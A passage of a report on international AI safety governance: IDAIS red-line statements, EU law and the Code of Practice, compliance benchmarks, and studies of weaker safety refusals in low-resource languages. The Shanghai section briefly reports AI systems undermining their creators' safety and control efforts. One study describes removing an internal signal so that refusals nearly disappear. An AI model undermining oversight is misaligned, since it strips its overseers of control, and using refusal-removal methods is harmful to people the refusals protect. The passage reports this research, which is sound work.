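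To enforce the lines, the signatories want governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Each country would adopt rules that met a common standard, and an international audit would check them. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for their AI. Developers would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line. The signatories also repeated the Oxford call for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

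The signatories in Beijing included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, whose companies would have to follow these rules. Their signatures did not bind the companies, but they make it harder to dismiss the red lines as a purely academic or Western idea.

### Venice: what to do before and after a line is crossed

The third dialogue, in September 2024, was mainly about enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals and asks states to cooperate on safety research even as they compete to build more capable AI.

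Participants in the dialogues want states to prepare for emergencies together. National AI safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger action. A new international body would bring these authorities together, and they would draw up a global plan for responding to severe incidents.

A safety assurance framework would require only limited testing for models below an early-warning threshold, which would be set below the red line. A model would exceed the threshold if, for example, tests suggested that it was close to being able to run a damaging cyberattack alone. Its developer would then have to submit a safety case arguing that the whole system is safe. Independent auditors would check the claims, and a government could forbid further training or release until outside experts approved them. After release, the developer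 would keep monitoring the model and shut it down if it was operating in conditions the safety case did not cover.

The signatories also want research on verification, meaning ways to check what developers and other states claim about their AI. China, for example, might want to confirm that an American company had run the tests it reported, without seeing the company's secrets. The signatories suggest audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Arms control has relied on trusted checks like these, and without them each side could suspect the other of only pretending to slow down.

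Published versions of the text differ in their demands. In the version above, a safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending. In the version Gardels reproduces, developers should show transparently that the probability of harm is low, and the funding target is a third. The quantitative demand is particularly ambitious because the signatories acknowledge that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist.

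### Shanghai: deception in today's systems

At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists stated that some existing AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, sees more urgency in it than in the earlier texts, which had placed the risks mostly in the future.

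The signatories again asked for rigorous testing before release and monitoring afterwards. They called for red lines that other countries can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. Their main new request was for research on AI that is "safe by design", with safety built in from the start instead of added to a finished system. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, had made a similar argument for its AI-45° Law.

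The word "propensity" needs stronger evidence than "capability" does, and tests designed to provoke deception cannot supply much of it.

According to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Hinton proposed that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. Governments could do this without giving rivals access to their most advanced systems.

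### London: why attackers came first

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its subject was what people might do with AI. The signatories mentioned loss of control only in the closing paragraph of their statement and did not use the term "red line".

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages. The signatories argue that AI is "lowering the floor" for who can cause harm and "raising the ceiling" on how much they can cause. They expect that within a year attackers with minimal capacity will gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities, which could let them shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids. Biological misuse follows the same pattern more slowly. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* (2025), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and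 biological threats, had already used the image of a rising ceiling for biology.

They put attackers first mainly because of timing. They say that frontier systems can already complete weeks of an expert team's coding work in hours, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. In July, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) similarly described AI-assisted attacks as an industrial-scale capability that had been a research curiosity 18 months earlier.

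The signatories give no calculation for their one-year forecast. In February the Shanghai AI Laboratory had judged the threat of advanced autonomous attacks to be low, although it had tested only models available by the end of January. The two views are compatible, because a criminal can benefit from a model's help long before the model can carry out a whole attack alone.

Politics probably mattered too, since the United States and China can both oppose terrorists and criminal gangs without giving up any weapons of their own. Xue Lan made a similar point a year earlier, when he told Euronews (2025) that rival governments do not want nuclear disasters in each other's countries because "it's not in their interest". The London signatories begin by asking states to recognise a "common threat" and say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

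This approach leaves out attacks by governments. The Chinese text of the London statement defines non-state actors as people who act without government authorisation, so a hacker employed by an intelligence agency falls outside the statement's main concern. The Paris Peace Forum, by contrast, lists state-affiliated groups alongside criminals among those trying to use AI to carry out entire attacks. The London statement's narrower subject may be easier to agree on, but it excludes some of the best-equipped attackers.

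The signatories also see cyberattacks as a warning of what could follow with biological threats and loss of control. Many of their remedies would help with all three. They want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay release, and to write these thresholds into a legal compact instead of relying only on voluntary promises. They also want trusted defenders to get early access to powerful models so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

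The signatories want DNA synthesis companies to check every order for dangerous sequences. They also want developers of open-weight models to remove high-risk biological knowledge from the training data, though they admit that this would only slow its spread.

They also appeal to people who prioritize development, arguing that the Chernobyl disaster damaged the nuclear industry for decades and that an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way. The stakes are given as trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese version.

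### The Chinese signatories

The same people from Chinese institutions repeatedly signed the statements. The table lists those who signed at least two of the first four, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Signatory | Institution | Statements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
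| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Tsinghua University | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing, Venice |
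| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Tian Tian | RealAI, a company | Beijing, Shanghai |
| He Tianxing | Tsinghua University, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Venice, Shanghai |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |

Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the Venice meeting but is not on this list of its signatories. He and Yao also signed the London declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

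The four people most closely connected with CnAISDA have each signed at least three statements. By 2025 the group of signatories had broadened. Nearly half of the 32 Shanghai signatories worked at Chinese institutions, including two at the state think tank CAICT and Pan Xudong, a researcher at Fudan. The co-founder of Stepfun, a Chinese developer, also signed.

### What the statements have influenced

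Zhang Ya-Qin made the boldest claim when he said, according to the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He did not name a policy, and as a convener he has an interest in the series. The organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) also reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing, but officials can politely express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

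The clearest documented effect is on other safety work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory took the five red lines as the starting point for its AI-45° Law, and later built a risk framework around red and yellow lines. Concordia AI brought the red lines to the 2024 intergovernmental summit in Seoul, where it proposed an international network to test for early signs that a model was approaching a red line. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites both the Oxford and Beijing statements. These examples show that the ideas have spread, although some of the people who spread them had signed the statements or later did.

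The connection to Chinese policy is more circumstantial. Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed the Venice call for early-warning thresholds in September 2024, and similar thresholds appeared five months later in the English version of a CnAISDA document. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark seven months after two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement. The signatories may have carried these ideas into their institutions, or both changes may reflect a wider shift in the field.

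The dialogues have given scientists access to senior officials. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI points out that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

A year later, in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for constant improvements to measures that "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes the remark in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control in relation to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used a broader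 idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. Xi's remark could reflect IDAIS's influence, but it isn't proof of it.

### Is the group too small and powerless to matter?

The word "consensus" can mislead, because the conveners choose whom to invite, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to come or sign. The statements show that some eminent scientists from rival countries agree, but not what most AI researchers believe. Gardels's argument also requires the signatories to be disinterested, but not all of them are, since they have included an Anthropic researcher and executives from Chinese AI companies.

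Supporters can reply that Pugwash also began with a few dozen selected scientists, and that a small group can agree on a detailed text in three days. Signatories from companies know how developers work. Other scientists can check the empirical claims, which matters more than the number of signatures.

Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the Venice statement was detailed about remedies but relatively vague about the risks. This is a fair criticism of the Venice text alone, but it refers back to the Beijing red lines, and the London statement describes particular attacks and targets. The scientists have been less precise about where a threshold should lie, which a regulator would need to know.

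The hardest objection to answer is that IDAIS cannot enforce its recommendations. Its scientists have no power over companies, and since 2023 they have called for mandatory registration and audits, which only governments can impose. Pugwash had no such power either, and its participants depended on governments willing to negotiate. IDAIS has recently focused mostly on proposals that such governments could use, including verification methods and a legal compact.

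Of the two governments that matter most, the dialogues have so far had better access to China's. Two of the five dialogues took place in China and none in the United States. The organisers' accounts describe meetings with senior Chinese officials but mention none with serving American ones. At a United Nations dialogue on AI in summer 2026, the American representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

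## European groups: safety as protection of rights and product users

The IDAIS scientists asked governments for binding rules on the most advanced AI. The European Union already has some, but they grew out of a more ordinary concern that AI systems can injure people or violate their rights. Europeans who work on AI safety have therefore borrowed from human rights law, product-safety law and engineering certification, in which a manufacturer must show in advance that a machine is safe enough to use. Some newer European groups worry mainly about catastrophe, and since 2025 an official code of practice has covered both concerns.

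### From guidelines to the AI Act

The usual European term is "trustworthy AI". It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission appointed the group's 52 academics, company representatives and campaigners in 2018. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and received more than 500 comments on its draft.

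The guidelines derive seven requirements from fundamental rights: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Safety in the narrow sense is only part of the second requirement. An assessment list turns the requirements into questions for developers, and the Commission planned to try it out in the summer of 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

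The experts also argued about losing control of AI. They could not agree on a short passage in their 2018 draft about longer-term concerns such as superintelligence. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked on a list of red lines that included AI that people can no longer understand or control. He later complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had softened these into "critical concerns" under pressure from industry.

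The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, repeats the seven requirements as non-binding principles in its preamble (Recital 27). Its binding articles work more like the EU's rules for toys and machinery. The articles ban some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones.

The Act treats software that ranks job applicants, for example, as high-risk. A company that sells it must identify the risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. The company then declares that the product meets the rules and attaches the CE mark found on other European goods. In most cases the company assesses itself. If it follows the official technical standards, regulators presume that it has met the requirements those standards cover.

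This approach suits a product with a known purpose. A general-purpose model can both rank applicants and write computer code, so lawmakers added separate duties for its developers. France, Germany and Italy resisted in late 2023 and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The final Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

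Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Amendments published in July 2026 moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Supporters of the Act still present it as good for business. *Apply AI Strategy*, by the EESC, a committee that advises the EU's institutions, argues that Europe should compete on reliability and trust while others compete on speed and scale.

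### Academic networks and certification

Two large research networks started in 2018. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, began with a vision document signed by 600 senior researchers and others, and now calls itself CAIRNE. It represents its members, builds collaborations and takes part in EU research calls. Its central idea is human-centred AI, which CLAIRE (2023) defined as AI that augments human intelligence instead of replacing it. In the same statement, CLAIRE called AI too important to leave to industry alone and asked for a large public effort. CAIRNE's *A European Vision for AI* also aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the network argues for AI that is both trustworthy and European.

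The other network, ELLIS, concentrates on machine learning and has 43 sites in 16 countries, according to ELLIS Unit Graz's *About ELLIS*. Its offshoot ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, does more work on safety. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* says ELSA favours basic research because when engineers rely on rules of thumb, they block one attack and somebody finds another. ELSA therefore looks for methods with mathematical guarantees. ELSA (2026) lists papers on certifying which pixels explain a model's decision and on a contest in which teams attacked and defended language models. ELSA's EU project was due to end in August 2026 after an extension, idw reported.

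Work on certification has gone furthest in Toulouse, the centre of Europe's aircraft industry. The city's AI institute, ANITI, and the related DEEL project bring machine-learning researchers together with aerospace companies. Aviation regulators expect evidence that software does what its specification requires, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a runway in fog. A neural network learns the task from examples, so engineers cannot check its rules line by line.

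DEEL researchers have worked on networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. Suppose one of these networks gives a positive score for "runway" and a negative score for "no runway", and it scores a certain image 0.8. Reversing the answer would require pushing the score below zero, so it can't be done with a change smaller than 0.8, measured as the mathematical distance between the original and altered images. This rules out every attack below that size, whereas an ordinary test can show only that the attempted attacks failed. However, the guarantee applies only to small changes to a given image, and the network might have misclassified the original.

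In France, this research can also reach government through Inria, the national computer science institute. Inria is one of four bodies in INESIA, the AI safety institute that France set up in 2025.

### COMPL-AI: turning legal principles into scores

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, worked with INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and the company LatticeFlow AI to build COMPL-AI, a system for measuring how well language models meet the AI Act's requirements. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts with six of the seven principles in the Act's Recital 27, omitting accountability because the Act names it without defining it. The paper groups the relevant passages of the Act under each principle, translates them into technical requirements that researchers already study, and chooses existing benchmarks to test those requirements.

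| What the Act asks for | Technical requirement | How COMPL-AI tests it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems should cope with errors and inconsistencies | Robustness and predictability | Adds spelling mistakes, dialect or new wording to exam questions and checks whether the model's answers get worse |
| Systems should resist attempts to alter their behaviour | Cyberattack resilience | Tries to make the model break its rules or reveal hidden instructions |
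| People should know when they are dealing with AI | Disclosure of AI | Asks the model in 74 scenarios whether it is human and counts the correct denials |
| Developers should document discriminatory effects | Fairness | Checks, among other things, whether the model's judgement of somebody's income depends on their sex |

Each test gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers average the tests for each requirement, then the requirements for each principle, then the principles. They weight everything equally because the Act does not rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score was 0.71, the average of 0.89 for general ability, 0.98 for estimating its own uncertainty, 0.97 for disclosing that it was an AI, and 0 for traceability. It scored 0 for traceability because, like every other model in the study, it had no built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-made.

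Guldimann and colleagues tested twelve models, including these four.

| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness and diversity | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

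Small models tended to be less robust, and nearly all the models scored poorly on fairness. The high scores for well-being came from tests of toxic language, which developers had already trained their models to avoid. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the work as a first step in translating the Act into technical requirements, according to INSAIT (2024).

The overall score is much less informative than its parts. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them, though they may still have memorised some. Without the whole privacy column, GPT-4 Turbo falls from 0.84 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B from 0.72 to 0.66. Equal weighting also lets good results hide bad ones, as with Mistral-7B, which scored 0.72 overall but only 0.27 for resisting attacks.

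Guldimann and colleagues judged that none of the models they tested fully complied with the EU AI Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about their training and data. They stress that COMPL-AI is not an official audit, and that nobody can convert its scores into a legal verdict until official standards exist.

COMPL-AI also did not measure human control. Guldimann and colleagues decided that the principle of human oversight concerns whole systems and places no technical requirement on a model. They included corrigibility but had no agreed definition or benchmark for it. In the Act, the word describes whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome of an AI system's decision, whereas for alignment researchers, including the Peking University group, it means that the system does not resist correction. A bank, for example, could reverse an unfair loan refusal without knowing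 whether its model would resist being switched off.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt *COMPL-AI*. It now runs on Inspect, the free British tool that the Shanghai laboratory also used, and has harder questions. The new scores are not comparable with those from 2024. The team plans to cover the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, but COMPL-AI's current list of tests includes none for self-replication or evading human oversight. INSAIT and LatticeFlow have also tested smaller models derived from DeepSeek's with COMPL-AI, and INSAIT reports significant compliance gaps.

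At the French bank BNP Paribas, staff who approve AI systems can now use COMPL-AI's tests through a web page. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a reviewer who asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. Somebody had to search a 209-line log for ten responses to answer the question. VERA lets reviewers open a score and see the tests and answers behind it. In a trial with ten people, the average time to answer a question fell from 56 seconds to 30. Most participants were research staff, though, and practice may explain some of the gain because everyone worked in the same order.

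VERA also has a summary score, weighted 35 per cent for resisting attacks, 25 for toxicity, and 20 each for privacy and robustness. If we apply those weights to the 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo gets 89 out of 100 and Mistral-7B gets 65. COMPL-AI's equal weights put them only 12 points apart, at 84 and 72. Quériaux and colleagues present the score as a guide for reviewers, not a final judgement.

Most of these benchmarks examine what a model writes. The Dutch nonprofit Aithos instead tests whether AI agents choose lawful actions, using ten scenarios based on the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. According to IT Brief UK, the scenarios include unlawful manipulation, misuse of personal data and failures of human oversight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted lawfully in only 54 per cent of cases (Chandler 2026, *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows*). Ten scenarios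 are too few to estimate how often agents break the law at work, but the results suggest that good behaviour in conversation is a poor predictor of how an agent will act.

### Rights advocates

Rights advocates see the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a typical failure. The tax authority selected benefit claims for checks using a risk model that counted a lack of Dutch nationality against people. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A more accurate model would not have solved the whole problem, because parents also needed to know why officials suspected them and to have a fair chance to object.

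AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich, investigates automated decisions in areas such as welfare, work and policing. It campaigns for people to be able to learn about and challenge these decisions. In 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, led more than a hundred groups in calling for an AI Act based on fundamental rights, including a ban on face recognition and similar surveillance in public places. The final Act restricts police use of live face recognition but allows exceptions.

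Since then, these groups have spent much of their effort defending rules the EU has already passed. EDRi and many other organisations opposed the Commission's late-2025 plans to loosen the EU's digital laws.

Both groups talk more about power and rights than about safety. They could find even a face recognition system that works perfectly unacceptable, because accurate surveillance may frighten people away from a protest, though a product engineer would usually consider better accuracy an improvement.

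### Groups concerned with catastrophe

The newer groups in Paris, Berlin and Brussels have priorities closer to those of American and British safety researchers, and some have taken money from effective-altruist donors. They work mainly to influence European and international rules.

The Future Society, founded in 2014, is the oldest of these groups. While lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, it argued that developers of more capable general-purpose models should have stricter duties.

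SaferAI, a group in Paris, rates how well AI companies manage risk and helps to write the technical standards that will support the Act. It worries about catastrophe and wants AI developers to address that risk with methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers decide how much risk is tolerable and estimate whether a design stays below that level.

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is also in Paris and does research, teaching and campaigning. In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. KIRA, a Berlin think tank, focuses on research and policy advice. Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the first *International AI Safety Report* and helped lead the drafting of the EU's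 code of practice.

### How the Code of Practice combines them

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the details open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The last, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists.

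A company that signs the safety chapter has to assess four risks for every model it covers, as CSET explains:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers;
- loss of control.

For each risk, the company works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares this estimate with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must justify its limits to the EU's AI Office, but the Code doesn't set a common numerical limit for acceptable risk.

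The company must also look for other dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The full text, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy as examples. The technical lists also include disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. Testers must show that their results are reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. These requirements are ordinary in engineering, but AI model developers have often failed to meet them.

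A danger outside the list of four counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affects the EU market significantly and can spread widely. If a leading model ranks women's job applications below men's and much weaker models do the same, the leading model's developer could argue that the bias is not a systemic risk, however many women it harms. The women would then have to rely on the Act's high-risk rules, most of which do not apply yet.

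The Act itself gave grounds for including loss of control. Recital 110 mentions problems in controlling models that do not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves. Some of the drafters had also warned about loss of control for years. Three working groups wrote the chapter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their subjects as risk assessment, technical measures and governance. Bengio, who had signed several IDAIS statements, chaired the technical group, and Privitera was one of his vice-chairs.

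Rights groups mostly objected to how the drafters ranked the risks. Recital 110 also mentions discrimination and disinformation, and early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, criticised this change, as did several politicians who had negotiated the Act. The final Code makes companies search for such risks but does not return discrimination to the compulsory list.

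Industry's public complaints were broader. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so its objection to the rest was evidently not about loss of control. METR (2025) has published a developer's framework organised around the same four risks, which shows how directly the list can shape a company's policy.

The chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind but asked the Commission to do much more. They had expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office to have a safety unit of 100 people and a team that follows developments at the frontier.

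### Present harm and extinction

Many European rights advocates share the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. They also suspect that such talk helps AI companies, because executives can appear responsible by worrying about a future superintelligence while resisting rules on the products they sell today. An AI system that wrongly stops someone's benefits can leave a family without rent money this month, and there is no scientific dispute that this can happen.

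European law partly supports this complaint. Duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, have applied since August 2025, but most of the rules that would protect job applicants and welfare claimants from high-risk systems have been postponed to 2027 and 2028. The Commission proposed the delay to reduce the burden on businesses and because the technical standards were late, not because of extinction fears. Rights groups and safety groups both opposed the campaign to loosen the rules.

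The main reply is that both kinds of harm often need the same remedies, such as independent testing, incident reports and people with the power to stop a system. A loss of control would also violate rights on a huge scale. According to ASIS International, the Commission's press release explaining the Code mentioned fundamental rights, biological weapons and loss of control in the same sentence.

A study from Rome complicates the claim that catastrophic risks get too much attention. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the dangers listed in the Code. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2 per cent whether it performs reliably. None tested whether it could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own, so these benchmarks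 alone would give the impression that researchers had neglected loss of control.

The study covers only part of the field, because Prandi and colleagues mostly chose commonly used benchmarks and left out specialised tests such as SecureBio, which they found OpenAI and Anthropic use. Shanghai AI Laboratory and others test self-replication separately. The finding is useful mainly to regulators, who should not accept high scores on common benchmarks as evidence that a company has addressed the dangers in the Code.

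Even with shared remedies, work on loss of control and work on discrimination compete for money and staff. An expert who spends a year testing whether models can copy themselves cannot spend that year investigating a welfare office. The two problems also need different evidence. A laboratory test can reveal dangerous abilities before release, but discrimination may appear only when investigators see how an office uses a system and talk to the people it has refused. The rights advocates' objection is therefore strongest as an argument about budgets and deadlines. It is a weaker argument for dropping loss of control from the Code, because that would not make the high-risk rules apply any sooner.

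## Asia beyond China, Africa and Latin America: safety as access and local fit

European safety law mostly concerns how AI products affect people. In much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, officials and researchers also ask whether people can use AI at all, whether it works in their languages, and who controls it. They may call a chatbot unsafe because it refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Yoruba. They may also object if only rich countries benefit from AI, or if a hospital relies on a foreign supplier that could cut off its service.

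Access to AI is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that colonial states and then foreign technology companies have undermined African control over African affairs. American and Chinese companies now provide much of the continent's AI. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. The paper also recalls a 2020 report that Chinese hackers had taken camera footage from the African Union's headquarters, which China denied.

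### Safety training weakens outside English

The best evidence that local fit is a safety matter comes from language. Developers design most safety training for English, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that its effects do not carry over reliably to low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. Swahili is one, although tens of millions of people speak it.

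Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the effect in 23 languages. They gave harmful and harmless requests to three small open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

| Languages | Share of web text | Harmful requests refused |
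|---|---|---|
| Ten high-resource languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish | Above 1% | 87.9% |
| Seven medium-resource languages, including Hindi, Korean and Thai | 0.1–1% | 78.9% |
| Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala | Below 0.1% | 43.9% |

Alibaba's model had the largest fall between the top and bottom groups, from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent. Google's had the smallest, from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent. Another AI model decided which answers were refusals. It agreed with human checkers on 92.5 per cent of a sample, and when it was wrong, it more often labelled an answer as a refusal than the reverse.

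A model might answer a dangerous request in Yoruba because it does not detect the danger, or because it detects it but does not act on it. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues examined the numbers inside each model as it processed requests. They averaged these numbers separately for harmful and harmless requests in the high-resource languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a scale of harmfulness. When they removed this difference from the models' calculations, refusals almost disappeared in Alibaba's model and fell below 15 per cent in the other two, which shows that the difference helps to produce refusals.

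Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher on this scale than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in high-resource languages. The models seem to register the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

This suggests a repair that doesn't require retraining the models. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to reset the threshold, then strengthened the signal whenever a request scored above it. Before the repair, the models refused harmful requests in low-resource languages about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Afterwards, the difference was 54.5 points.

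Other researchers disagree about how well the models detect harm. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports Aziz and colleagues. Harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than 10 per cent of the refusal signal they produced in English, although the models seemed to represent what the requests meant. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that detection gets worse in languages with less data when harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. If so, recalibration will help less in these cases, because it can only amplify a signal the model already has.

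Aziz and colleagues used models from 2024. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in ten African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Wolof and isiZulu. They wrote about 2,000 requests for each language, set in local situations such as ethnic tensions or political disputes, and native speakers checked the requests. Each situation had two safe requests and two unsafe ones, so a model could not do well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models.

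| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is small for the best commercial model and very large for small open-weight models, which are the easiest to run on cheap computers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, assigned these scores and may have been biased toward the related model at the top of the table.

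The language scores also change how we should read the earlier study. Azime and colleagues found many cases of "incidental non-assistance", in which a model failed to help only because its answer was broken or irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, writes so badly in African languages that many of its answers to dangerous requests may have been useless to a criminal. But a model that learns better Hausa without learning when to refuse will become more dangerous. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would also overstate the safety of the models that write worst.

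### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has tried to bring regional concerns like these into a research agenda that Chinese and Western scientists share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting there on 26 April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended.

Eight experts planned it, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had all taken part in IDAIS. They prepared a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and the research plans of developers and government institutes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times to keep the points that most participants agreed on. The contributors included people from American developers, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI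 and the Japanese and Korean safety institutes, but they spoke only for themselves.

The document divides technical research into three areas.

| Area | Main question | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
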